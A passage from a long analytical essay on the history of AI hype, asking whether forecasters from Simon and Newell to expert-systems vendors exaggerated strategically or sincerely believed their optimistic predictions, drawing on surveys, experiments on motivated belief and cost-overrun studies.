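Cheap tools for personal computers also sold fewer than the 70,000 copies forecast. The Lisp forecast was probably further off than it looks, because Harmon moved two more products into the Lisp category after making the forecast.

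The market was still growing, however. Harmon estimated that American tool vendors took in $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including their consulting work. He announced that "the AI winter is over" and expected 1991 and 1992 to be better still. He also graded his 11 general predictions for 1989, judging eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. One of the eight was that the overall market would grow slowly.

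Harmon got his figures largely from vendors, and he admitted that his past estimates had usually been a little high. His readers managed and developed expert systems, and presumably wanted to hear that their field had a future. His sources and his audience could both push a forecast upwards without any dishonesty on his part. He printed his misses next to his new forecasts, which someone deliberately inflating the market would be unlikely to do. A competing $995 report from the research firm Ovum gave figures about twice as high as his, and Harmon suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts.

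Market researchers could also earn money from sceptical reports. In a 1985 report on AI, the research firm INPUT complained of a "carnival element of conning the rubes" in how people sold computer technology, especially in the terms they used. The report quoted a software manager who expected sellers would soon claim that anything with "a slick algorithm" used AI.

The size of the boom is hard to establish because the term was used loosely. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook that values the AI industry at billions of dollars in 1988. That total includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware, while Harmon counted only American vendors of expert-systems tools. Phillips found that even reputable magazines gave very different figures for the same year. Anyone promoting a small expert-systems company could describe it as part of a far larger industry.

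### The collapse of Lisp machines

The worst failures were among the companies that made Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that many AI researchers preferred. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., the best-known makers, both relied on technology from MIT. Their customers were mostly laboratories and a few adventurous companies. Ordinary corporate computer departments didn't want another kind of machine or another language, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. An expert system also needed data from the company's other software, so somebody had to write code to connect them.

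Meanwhile, general-purpose computers were getting cheaper and faster. According to Harmon, Lisp vendors realised in 1987 and 1988 how few companies would ever buy their tools. Around the same time, DARPA, whose research money had made up a large part of the AI market, began cutting its spending.

Phillips attributes much of this to "not completely unwarranted" hubris about how far Lisp would change computing. The people who made that mistake had staked their own companies on it. Strategic exaggeration doesn't explain why someone would build a business around a machine they expected few people to buy. Many customers kept using expert systems after they stopped wanting Lisp. Harmon found that Aion, which sold tools for the mainframes companies already owned, did very well in 1989.

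### What worked, and for how long

Digital Equipment Corporation had good reason to publicise the savings it claimed for XCON, because it sold computers to companies that wanted to build expert systems. But it also kept paying for more systems of its own, which is better evidence of their value than its savings figure. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, it had 40 in use by 1988, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with estimated savings of $10 million a year.

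In a comment on Monash's article, a former Digital engineer recalled hearing the sales pitch for XCON before he saw how the program worked. XCON was supposed to pick the best rule to apply at each moment, so that developers could add new rules as they learned them. In practice, new rules tended to send the program into an endless loop, and developers spent hours looking for the cause. They eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order, which defeated the purpose of letting the program choose. They also handled some of the hardest parts of the job with ordinary code. The engineer still thought XCON "quite useful". If he is right, the hype was about how XCON worked rather than what it did for the company.

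To find out how long commercial expert systems lasted, Gill traced by telephone an important subset of those listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 about a third were thriving, and companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. This usually happened because users didn't accept a system, its developers left, the company couldn't manage the change from building it to maintaining it, or priorities shifted. Failure to meet technical or economic targets was a less common reason.

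Gill depended on what people at these companies told him, and some may have preferred to blame management rather than a system they had championed. The distinction between technical and managerial failure is also not entirely clear. If every new rule can break a program in ways that only its developers know how to fix, as with XCON, the company is much more likely to lose the system when they leave. Still, the early vendors had no ten-year-old expert systems to learn from, and could easily have believed that a program that worked on delivery would go on working.

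Some successes may have received too little publicity. Monash recalls a United Airlines speaker telling a small conference in 1984 that the airline's in-house system for pricing flights earned it more than $100 million a year. Monash assumed the speaker had misspoken, though others there took him seriously, and the airline didn't let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time. If the figure was even roughly right, United had a strong reason to keep its competitors from hearing about the system, while a vendor whose best demonstration was a wine adviser had every reason to seek publicity.

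### Warnings from people who stood to gain

The 1984 panel on the "dark ages" of AI, where Drew McDermott described an AI winter, took place while the market was still rising. Roger Schank of Yale, who had just started an educational software company, gave the sharpest warning. McDermott and colleagues record him saying that large corporations were staffing new AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed their employers, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior Defense Department officials and research funding to fall.

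Patrick Winston of MIT feared another round of disappointment before Schank did. In 1982 he told Fortune, in an article Muehlhauser quotes, that AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce. His account of that earlier period closely matches Moravec's.

Other speakers on the panel were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures but enough successes to keep government money coming. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had created XCON, thought customers with inflated hopes would become better informed and carry on when AI disappointed them, rather than turn against it. When an audience member asked for successful systems besides XCON, he named several, but admitted that he didn't know how much their owners used them or what they saved. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State, who introduced himself as one of the few academics without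 a business, predicted an "AI dusk" that might even be good for research.

Under the simplest version of the incentive explanation, Schank and Drew McDermott should have kept quiet. But their interests went beyond that year's sales. A founder who needs investors by the spring gains from high expectations, while a professor who will need grants for another twenty years has a lot to lose from a crash. The panel discussed this openly, and John McDermott described research funding as probably the support they needed most. Schank's warning also suited his position. He said that startups founded by AI researchers, like his, didn't "present the same problem" as the new groups in big corporations.

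So incentives can account for the warnings, but an explanation that covers both boasting and warning risks covering anything. To be testable, it has to predict who will boast and who will warn. One reasonable prediction is that people will be more cautious the longer they expect to depend on the field's reputation, and less cautious the more they need the next sale. The panel is much too small to test this. The panelists were also speaking to colleagues, and a fair test would compare their remarks with what they told investors.

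The panel makes it harder to excuse the vendors on grounds of ignorance. By 1984, well-known researchers were saying publicly that expectations exceeded what the technology could do, so anyone selling expert systems could have heard the case against the more extravagant claims. Forecasters in the late 1950s had no comparable record of AI failures to consult.

Schank also told a story that did not obviously involve money. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the problems were fun, he wanted to work on them, and he thought he could solve them in ten years. He told the audience, "It's been ten years. I haven't done them."

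## The case that the early forecasters believed what they said

Schank seems to have believed his ten-year estimate when he gave it, and the founders of AI may have believed theirs. On this view, they watched machines do things that only educated people had done before and drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion about what would come next.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, tried to judge the field's first plan, the 1955 Dartmouth workshop proposal that gave AI its name, using only what people knew at the time. The organisers thought ten researchers could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. They had long experience of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing mathematics that took people years of training, and there was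 little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that predictions this plausible have rarely turned out so wrong, but they think a careful observer could have suspected that the early successes were the easy ones. The proposal was also a request for money from the Rockefeller Foundation, so the organisers did have a financial incentive.

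### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
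3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length the reasons Simon and Newell gave for their forecasts. Until then, computers had mostly solved problems for which someone could write down a complete procedure. Simon and Newell had worked with J. C. Shaw on a program that looked for proofs of theorems using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer. Other people's programs could tell the letter A from the letter O, play a fair game of checkers and compose music. Simon admitted that his assertions were "very strong" and warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Someone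 who wanted only to impress the audience could easily have left out that warning, although such a warning can also make a speaker more persuasive.

The deadline also suggests sincerity. Simon was 41 and could expect to still be working in 1967, when anyone could check whether a computer was chess champion. A vaguer forecast would have been safer if he had doubted this one.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in a letter to the journal. He worked at RAND, the research institute funded largely by the Air Force, where Newell also had a post. Garvey quotes him as calling the claims "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Bellman (1958), in *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. This is an early explanation of AI hype in terms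 of incentives, although the reward Bellman had in mind was reputation rather than money.

In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) read Bellman as calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they answered each charge. In a passage that Garvey quotes, they said they wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society to concern themselves with" developments they thought were only a decade away. They were openly seeking attention. If they believed the forecasts, this wasn't strategic exaggeration, but a more startling forecast still served their purpose better.

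Simon never apologised for the predictions. In 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a citation, and their exchange is preserved as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon was 82 and had won a Nobel prize, so he had little need for another grant. He called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The chess forecast had missed its date by thirty years, so he must have judged success by something other than timing, perhaps by whether the forecasts pointed in the right direction or got people's attention.

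### Did the forecasts follow the money?

The talk can't have been a bid for ARPA's money, because ARPA didn't exist until 1958. Garvey argues that the predictions led the new agency to take an interest in AI and fund it generously. He may be right, but the predictions' effect is little evidence of why Simon and Newell made them. Simon had also committed himself to the research years earlier. According to This Could Be Important's *Herbert Simon*, by 1954 he thought that simulating human problem-solving on a computer was the best way to understand it.

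This rules out only one sponsor. RAND already depended on military funding, and Garvey notes that the society Simon was addressing had deep ties to the military.

AI researchers mostly made their boldest forecasts outside the lean years, which is evidence against Patrick Winston's recollection that they exaggerated because they were short of money. Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, a period that includes ARPA's most generous years. Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Such forecasts became rare after money tightened in the 1970s.

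ARPA may not have required such forecasts either. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, wrote in 1960, before he took the job, that people and computers would work as partners for some time before machines could do much thinking alone. An Air Force study had suggested that this period would last about 15 years. Licklider commented that it "may be 10 or 500", so a researcher didn't need to promise him a thinking machine by 1970 to get his attention.

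This test has two problems. Laboratories that already have money may exaggerate to keep it, which is part of Moravec's account. And the sponsors of the 1970s wanted military applications and milestones, so a researcher who needed their money had good reason to stop talking about human-level machines.

*Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of a 1972 meeting in Italy, makes the second problem look serious. At the meeting, ten men from machine intelligence and related industries discussed the dangers of their work. The study argues that their claim that it was "too early" to speculate about social effects was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. If so, money can encourage caution as well as boasting. The timing is strong evidence that the founders did not invent their forecasts to win ARPA grants, but only moderate evidence that they had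 no financial motives at all.

### Forecasters with less to gain

Alan Turing made his best-known forecast in 1950, before there was an AI field to fund. He expected that by about 2000 a computer would be able to convince many questioners, in a short typed conversation, that it was a person.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, published a series of bolder forecasts, which Muehlhauser traced to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. His guess was conditional on it happening within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

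In 1962 Good predicted this explosion for 1978 and estimated the cost at around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1965 he would say only that a machine far surpassing any person would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1970 he expected it around 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good didn't run an AI laboratory that depended on these dates. He stated his uncertainty and moved his forecast later as time passed, but he was still much too optimistic.

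So people could make this mistake without a grant at stake. Turing and Good may still have enjoyed being provocative, and we remember them partly for their striking predictions.

A bet provides more direct evidence of belief. At a party during a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, as he recalls in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). McCarthy and Donald Michie each took half the bet.

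Levy won the bet. The sum was small compared with a laboratory's budget, and the forecast was about chess, not general intelligence. But McCarthy volunteered his opinion over a game, when no grant depended on it, and then bet his own money on it. His forecast was also more cautious than Simon's, because eleven years after the Pittsburgh talk he still allowed programmers ten years just to beat the champion of Scotland.

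Others with little to gain were much less optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, said in a 1961 discussion that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a completely different kind of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky's optimistic case in the 1961 discussion. He told them he was "not at all converted", and asked how long he would have to wait when Minsky bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person.

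Muehlhauser thinks that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. If he is right, the optimists could have made a better forecast from what was known at the time. They could still have been sincere. Optimists are more likely than sceptics to join a new field, and funders may then favour the optimists among those who join.

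### What researchers told a pollster

The earliest known survey on the subject dates from 1972. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows.

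| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Sources differ on how many people this represents. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, repeats Michie's figure of 67 in *Michie Survey*. Grace (2015) counts 63 in *Michie and overoptimism*. Most likely 67 people took part and 63 answered this question. Michie refers to "those replying" to another question in the poll, so some participants evidently left questions blank. Neither he nor Grace confirms this explanation, and the rounded percentages fit both numbers about equally well. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

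The poll offered few options, and apparently none between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to round up or down. Even so, the median answer was 50 years. Grace points out that almost all later surveys up to 2015 had shorter medians, typically 30 to 40 years.

Published forecasts from the same era look very different from the poll. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with a collection of published forecasts whose median wait is 30 years. All six forecasts in the collection from before 1980 fall below that median. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, each early forecast would have had about a 1 in 2 chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been about 1 in 64.

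A poll reaches people who would never have volunteered a forecast. Someone who expects human-level AI in 60 years, or has no idea when to expect it, is unlikely to give a speech about it, and a reporter is unlikely to report that view. Public forecasts can therefore be far more optimistic than the field as a whole, even when every speaker is sincere. The poll's respondents also had less to gain, since no sponsor would reward an individual answer, yet more than a quarter of them expected human-level machines by 1992.

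But the poll is weaker evidence about the 1950s. By 1972 researchers had seen fifteen years of slow progress, and some had presumably become more cautious. The poll also didn't measure how confident respondents were.

### Quotations that made the hype look worse

In November 1970 Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw it in print. He later said that Darrach had made it up. The first deadline was still three years away when he first denied it, so he wasn't trying to escape a failed forecast.

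The rest of the article gives good reason to believe him. Darrach describes following the robot, Shakey, down a corridor at about four miles an hour and watching it push a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that Darrach never saw a demonstration, because the laboratory was changing computers throughout his visit. He also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months, although the real robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

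People still repeat the quotation. *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on AIWS.net, presents it as Minsky's "bold claim" and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

Nobody disputes what Minsky wrote in 1967, so discarding the quotation doesn't make him a sceptic. He later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years. McCarthy was privately giving a similar range by 1972, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981.

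In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He was discussing which jobs people would keep, and he expected these to include work in rough physical surroundings, work done face to face with others, and some kinds of problem-solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. The context makes the forecast about employment more modest, but it does less to moderate the technical claim, which was still very bold. Simon argued from comparative advantage that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest edge over them, and this could be true even if machines were able to do everything.

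Critics of AI hype have exaggerated too. In *AI: great expectations* (1988), a column for a manufacturing magazine, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would simply talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he went back to the original paper. In it, the professor, Bernard Widrow, had described a future computer that people would teach "with the language of men" instead of programming it. Widrow planned to build a larger network within the next year, but gave no date for the end of programming. Brooks admitted "overstating the things that I said he was overstating", though he still thought Widrow's claims wildly overblown.

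Even an accurate list of failed forecasts will make the past look more optimistic than it was because, as AI Impacts points out, the forecasts that have already failed are disproportionately the ones with short timelines. When Grace wrote in 2015, the only forecasts in Michie's survey that had failed were those of 20 years or less, which came from about a quarter of respondents. The largest group expected to wait more than 50 years and may still be right.

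### Errors in reasoning

Even if the early forecasters were sincere, that would not explain why so many of them were too optimistic, since honest guesses should sometimes be too pessimistic. Shannon thought in 1963 that technology forecasts were usually too pessimistic, because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. Critics of AI have proposed several mistakes that would bias forecasts towards optimism even without financial incentives.

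The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers in a 1965 report for RAND, Newell's institute. One of his main complaints was that they treated success on a simple problem as progress towards general intelligence, like someone who climbs a tree and claims to be on the way to the moon. Fortune later called this the "first-step fallacy". Methods that work on a simple problem often fail on a larger one because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively.

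Michie gives an example from language. If city councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, "they" means the councillors. If the reason is that "they" advocated revolution, "they" means the women. The grammar is identical, so a program needs some information about politics to work out who "they" are. A program that handles sentences about coloured blocks may be almost no progress towards solving that problem, even though it appears to understand English.

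Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but came to think it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded to it and often misrepresented it when they did. Their reaction looks more like overconfidence than a calculated lie, although people with grants to protect also have reason to ignore a critic.

In a 1976 essay, Drew McDermott, who later warned of an AI winter, identified a more basic error. Programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then credited the program with understanding or having goals. He suggested replacing such a name with a meaningless code and seeing whether the program still seemed intelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find a similar problem in the Dartmouth proposal, where ordinary human terms hid a lot of complexity and gave "an illusion of understanding".

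The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell brought several of these ideas together in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She lists four fallacies:

- Progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence.
- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- A program has the mental abilities its makers name it after.
- Intelligence is entirely in the brain and can be separated from the body.

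These errors could mislead someone with no money at stake, so they can explain the forecasts of Turing, Good and the optimists in Michie's poll, which the need for grants can't. But they don't fit every case neatly. Good avoided the second error, writing in 1962 that the main difficulty was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would then cost many times more but was probably possible, and going from the baby to a Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. He still expected all of it by 1978. DARPA's planners in 1983 badly underestimated how hard computer vision would be, as the second error would predict, yet they met their goals for speech, which people also find easy.

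Brooks, who has watched several booms from inside the field, thinks that the people driving each new wave of hype "really do believe" they have cracked AI once and for all. His 1988 column contains some evidence. When neural networks were coming back into fashion after a first boom in the early 1960s, he noticed that the old-timers, "immunized" by that boom, seemed less excited than the new converts. If everyone had been exaggerating for money, the veterans would have had the same reason to join in. Their caution suggests that they had learned from an honest mistake. But Brooks also noticed that people were already writing business plans for neural-network companies, though the networks had rarely achieved anything outside a computer simulation. Those founders may have been sincere, but they also had a strong financial reason to believe their claims.

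## Why exaggeration and belief are hard to tell apart

The people writing those business plans may have believed in neural networks partly because they hoped to make money from them. If so, incentives and sincere belief aren't competing explanations for their claims, because the incentives helped produce the belief. Money can also make public claims more optimistic without changing anyone's mind, because funders can choose to back people with optimistic forecasts. Neither process requires anyone to lie, but both leave much the same record as strategic exaggeration: people who needed money made confident promises, and the results were disappointing.

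### Coming to believe a sales pitch

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they expect to profit from persuading others. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took a short intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about this. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

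Those who expected to sell themselves put their probability of coming in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. This result was fragile, because removing one unusually pessimistic person from the comparison group would have made it statistically insignificant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. The correct average was 50% in both experiments, because half of each group comes in the top two. Even those who didn't expect to sell themselves were therefore overconfident, and expecting to sell roughly doubled the overconfidence on average across the two experiments.

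The extra confidence made contestants more persuasive. Before the meetings, the experimenters gave each contestant a hint about their result that had a one in four chance of being wrong, so luck made some people more confident than others with the same result. Each additional percentage point of confidence raised listeners' estimate of the contestant's chances by about 0.3 points, even though contestants spoke only one scripted sentence. An investor who backs the founder who seems most convinced may therefore be right that the founder is sincere but still learn little about whether the product will work.

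Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found one way such beliefs form. When people who expected to persuade others could gather information about their own performance, they searched in a way that tended to bring good news. An AI laboratory could easily do something similar. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, points out that developers often test systems on data that doesn't represent the conditions of real use, so an honestly reported score can still be misleading. Thais also argues that funders who expect quick returns reward researchers for exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is. A researcher under that pressure has little reason to look for flaws in a test that is going well.

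Judging one's own intelligence differs from judging a technology, though. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied beliefs about the outside world at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign people to argue for or against a motion. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions and paid them for accurate answers. Some questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, they asked whether more than 35% of British survey respondents thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

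Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave almost identical answers. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7.2 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that suited its case. They were also 5.9 points apart on whether the proposing side would win most of the debates in other rooms. But the researchers found no clear difference in how debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

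The gaps were about as large after debaters had listened to the other side for an hour. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. More experienced debaters showed less bias about the facts, but no less about their side's chances. The bias seems to arise partly because debaters spent their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for how one-sided those arguments were. Someone who spends two months writing a grant application does much the same thing for far longer.

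These effects are small. If both sides moved equally, each shifted by less than four points, far too little to turn a private expectation of ten years into one of three. Schwardmann and colleagues also calculate that their effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Years of promoting a research programme might produce a much larger bias than 15 minutes of preparation, or repeated failures might reduce it. So the experiments give good reason to think that AI researchers held motivated beliefs, but little indication of how much of the overpromising those beliefs explain.

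### Ten honest laboratories

Suppose a funder asks ten laboratories how long it will take to build a program that translates novels well, and the true answer is 20 years. Every laboratory reports its honest estimate. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years, so about two thirds of them fall between 15 and 25 years. The funder backs the laboratory with the shortest estimate.

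The earliest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of five years, that is 7.7 years, so the winner typically promises a result in about 12.3 years. The winning date is almost certain to be too early, because it can be late only if all ten laboratories err on the late side, which has a probability of one in 1,024. A funder who repeats this exercise will conclude that the laboratories it supports overpromise by nearly eight years, even though every laboratory gave an honest estimate and the ten estimates were right on average.

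More competition makes the error larger. With two laboratories the winner is 2.8 years early on average, and with a hundred it is 12.5 years early. The error shrinks if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes, as researchers with the same teachers and methods probably would. If the correlation between any two laboratories' errors is 0.75, the winner of ten is only about 3.8 years early on average. But a mistake that all ten share could then matter much more than the funder's choice of laboratory.

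*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) proves a general version of this result for transport projects. If forecasts are right on average, and a better forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, then the projects that go ahead will do worse than forecast on average. This holds even if the forecast is only one influence on the decision. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and overpay.

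This kind of selection probably didn't happen at ARPA in the 1960s, which gave money to favoured laboratories without making them compete on forecast dates. It fits venture capital better, since investors choose among many founders with different forecasts. Selection may also partly explain the gap between published forecasts and the answers in Michie's 1972 poll.

Selection can also encourage deliberate exaggeration. Nine laboratories in the example lose because their dates are later than the winner's. If they learn this, they have a reason to name an earlier date next time, whatever they believe. Those that refuse may run out of money, leaving only optimists and exaggerators in the field.

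### "Error or lie?"

The best-known attempt to infer dishonesty from failed forecasts alone is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Railways ran over by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and roads by 20%.

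The researchers argued that if the errors were honest mistakes, about as many projects would come in under the forecast as over it. Honest forecasters should also improve with experience and better methods, but the overruns showed no sign of shrinking over 70 years. The researchers concluded that strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying", explained the pattern best, though they granted that they had not finally proved it. The same argument could be made about AI, where the famous forecasts also erred mostly in one direction for decades.

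They rejected optimism as an explanation because they thought it implausible that a whole profession would deceive itself for 70 years. They thought incentives explained the optimistic estimates better, and that "optimism" chosen in response to incentives is really deliberate deception. This leaves out motivated belief, in which incentives influence what people sincerely believe. The debaters had an incentive to favour their own side, but they still gave biased answers in private, when accuracy would have earned them more.

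Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who study errors of judgement, also questioned whether experts reliably learn from their mistakes. Flyvbjerg (2021) recounts their 2003 exchange in Harvard Business Review in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. Optimism bias by definition produces errors in one direction, and it can persist for a long time if planners see each project as unique or change jobs before the costs are known. So optimism bias would also produce roughly the pattern that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found.

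Kahneman and Flyvbjerg continued the discussion in private. Kahneman asked to meet people who faced political pressure over forecasts, and Flyvbjerg arranged an interview with senior planning officials in the New York region. They eventually agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both matter, and Flyvbjerg now says that both are responsible.

Selection complicates the question further, because it can produce one-sided errors from unbiased forecasts. It also explains why experience might not help. In the ten-laboratory example, no laboratory has a systematic error to learn from, so the winners will keep missing their dates until everyone's estimates become more precise.

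Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 road and rail proposals from Sweden to estimate how large the effect could be. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create imperfect forecasts, and selected the 100 projects that looked best on those forecasts. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast. A standard deviation of 50% produced overruns of around 30%, slightly above the average in the 2002 study. This doesn't explain why as many as 86% of projects ran over, but it means that a large average overrun is poor evidence of lying. They write that "while we can refute the argument of Flyvbjerg, we cannot refute his conclusion."

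Their result also makes the gap in accuracy between rail and road forecasts weaker evidence of slanting than it first seemed. Competition for grants strengthens selection as well as the temptation to slant, so even honest rail forecasts would disappoint more than honest road forecasts. The result doesn't affect the direct evidence of slanting on rail projects.

### What people admit

Interviews can provide evidence of intent that forecasting errors can't. Martin Wachs, who studied American transit planning, spoke to planners, engineers and economists who said they had been made to "cook" forecasts to get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician. Flyvbjerg quotes an engineer who explained low estimates by saying that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

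Academics have made similar admissions about grants. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 academics about the statements in grant applications that describe how the research might benefit the wider world. According to Times Higher Education, the interviewees were senior staff at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia. *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016), the pair's own summary of the findings, quotes a British professor on such a statement: "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." Another said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies."

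These academics are plainly describing strategic exaggeration, because they separate what they wrote from what they believed. But an Australian lecturer thought applicants were being imaginative rather than lying. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said a small number of proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could spot implausible claims. British funders also said they judged applications mainly on the quality of the research and allowed applicants to explain why no benefit was likely, so exaggerating may have helped the academics less than they imagined.

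The interviews support Moravec's account of escalating promises to ARPA, but only indirectly. Many of the academics thought that nobody could predict the benefits of basic research, so they treated the statement as a ritual. A professor who invents a social benefit on a form might be perfectly honest about what an experiment will achieve and when. Fifty people at two universities are also too few to show how common the practice is. (Chubb and Watermeyer note that journalists reported their findings under sensationalist headlines.)

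*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to convince investors and secure funds. They also worried that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear more than they could deliver. Slight exaggeration might explain why a laboratory that expects to need five years promises four, but it doesn't explain a forecast that misses by decades unless many small exaggerations build on one another.

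Interviews are also much better at detecting lies than at detecting motivated beliefs, because someone who has come to believe their own sales pitch has no lie to admit.

### Four tests on three eras

A gap between a speaker's private and public statements suggests strategic exaggeration, but if the statements match, the belief could be motivated or an honest mistake. Timing can help separate those two, because a belief someone held before having a stake in it can't have come from that stake.

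After missing a predicted date, an honest forecaster should become more cautious, an exaggerator may repeat the promise for as long as it brings in money, and a motivated believer tends to find an excuse. A speaker who bets their own money on a claim probably believes it, but the bet doesn't show why they believe it.

| Test | DARPA | Fifth Generation | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private against public statements | Kelly raised researchers' own estimates by about 20%; Cooper thought Japan was behind but used the threat. *Exaggeration by managers* | Feigenbaum praised the project in Tokyo and warned against it at home. *Unclear* | Inference advertised a speed advantage before it had one. *Exaggeration by one company* |
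| Timing | Early researchers made bold forecasts before ARPA existed; managers added dates and weapons when they had to persuade Congress. *Belief, then exaggeration* | Feigenbaum believed in expert systems before he had companies, but his alarm about Japan came later. *Mixed* | Founders probably underestimated the work of installation before investors pressed them. *Sincere error at first* |
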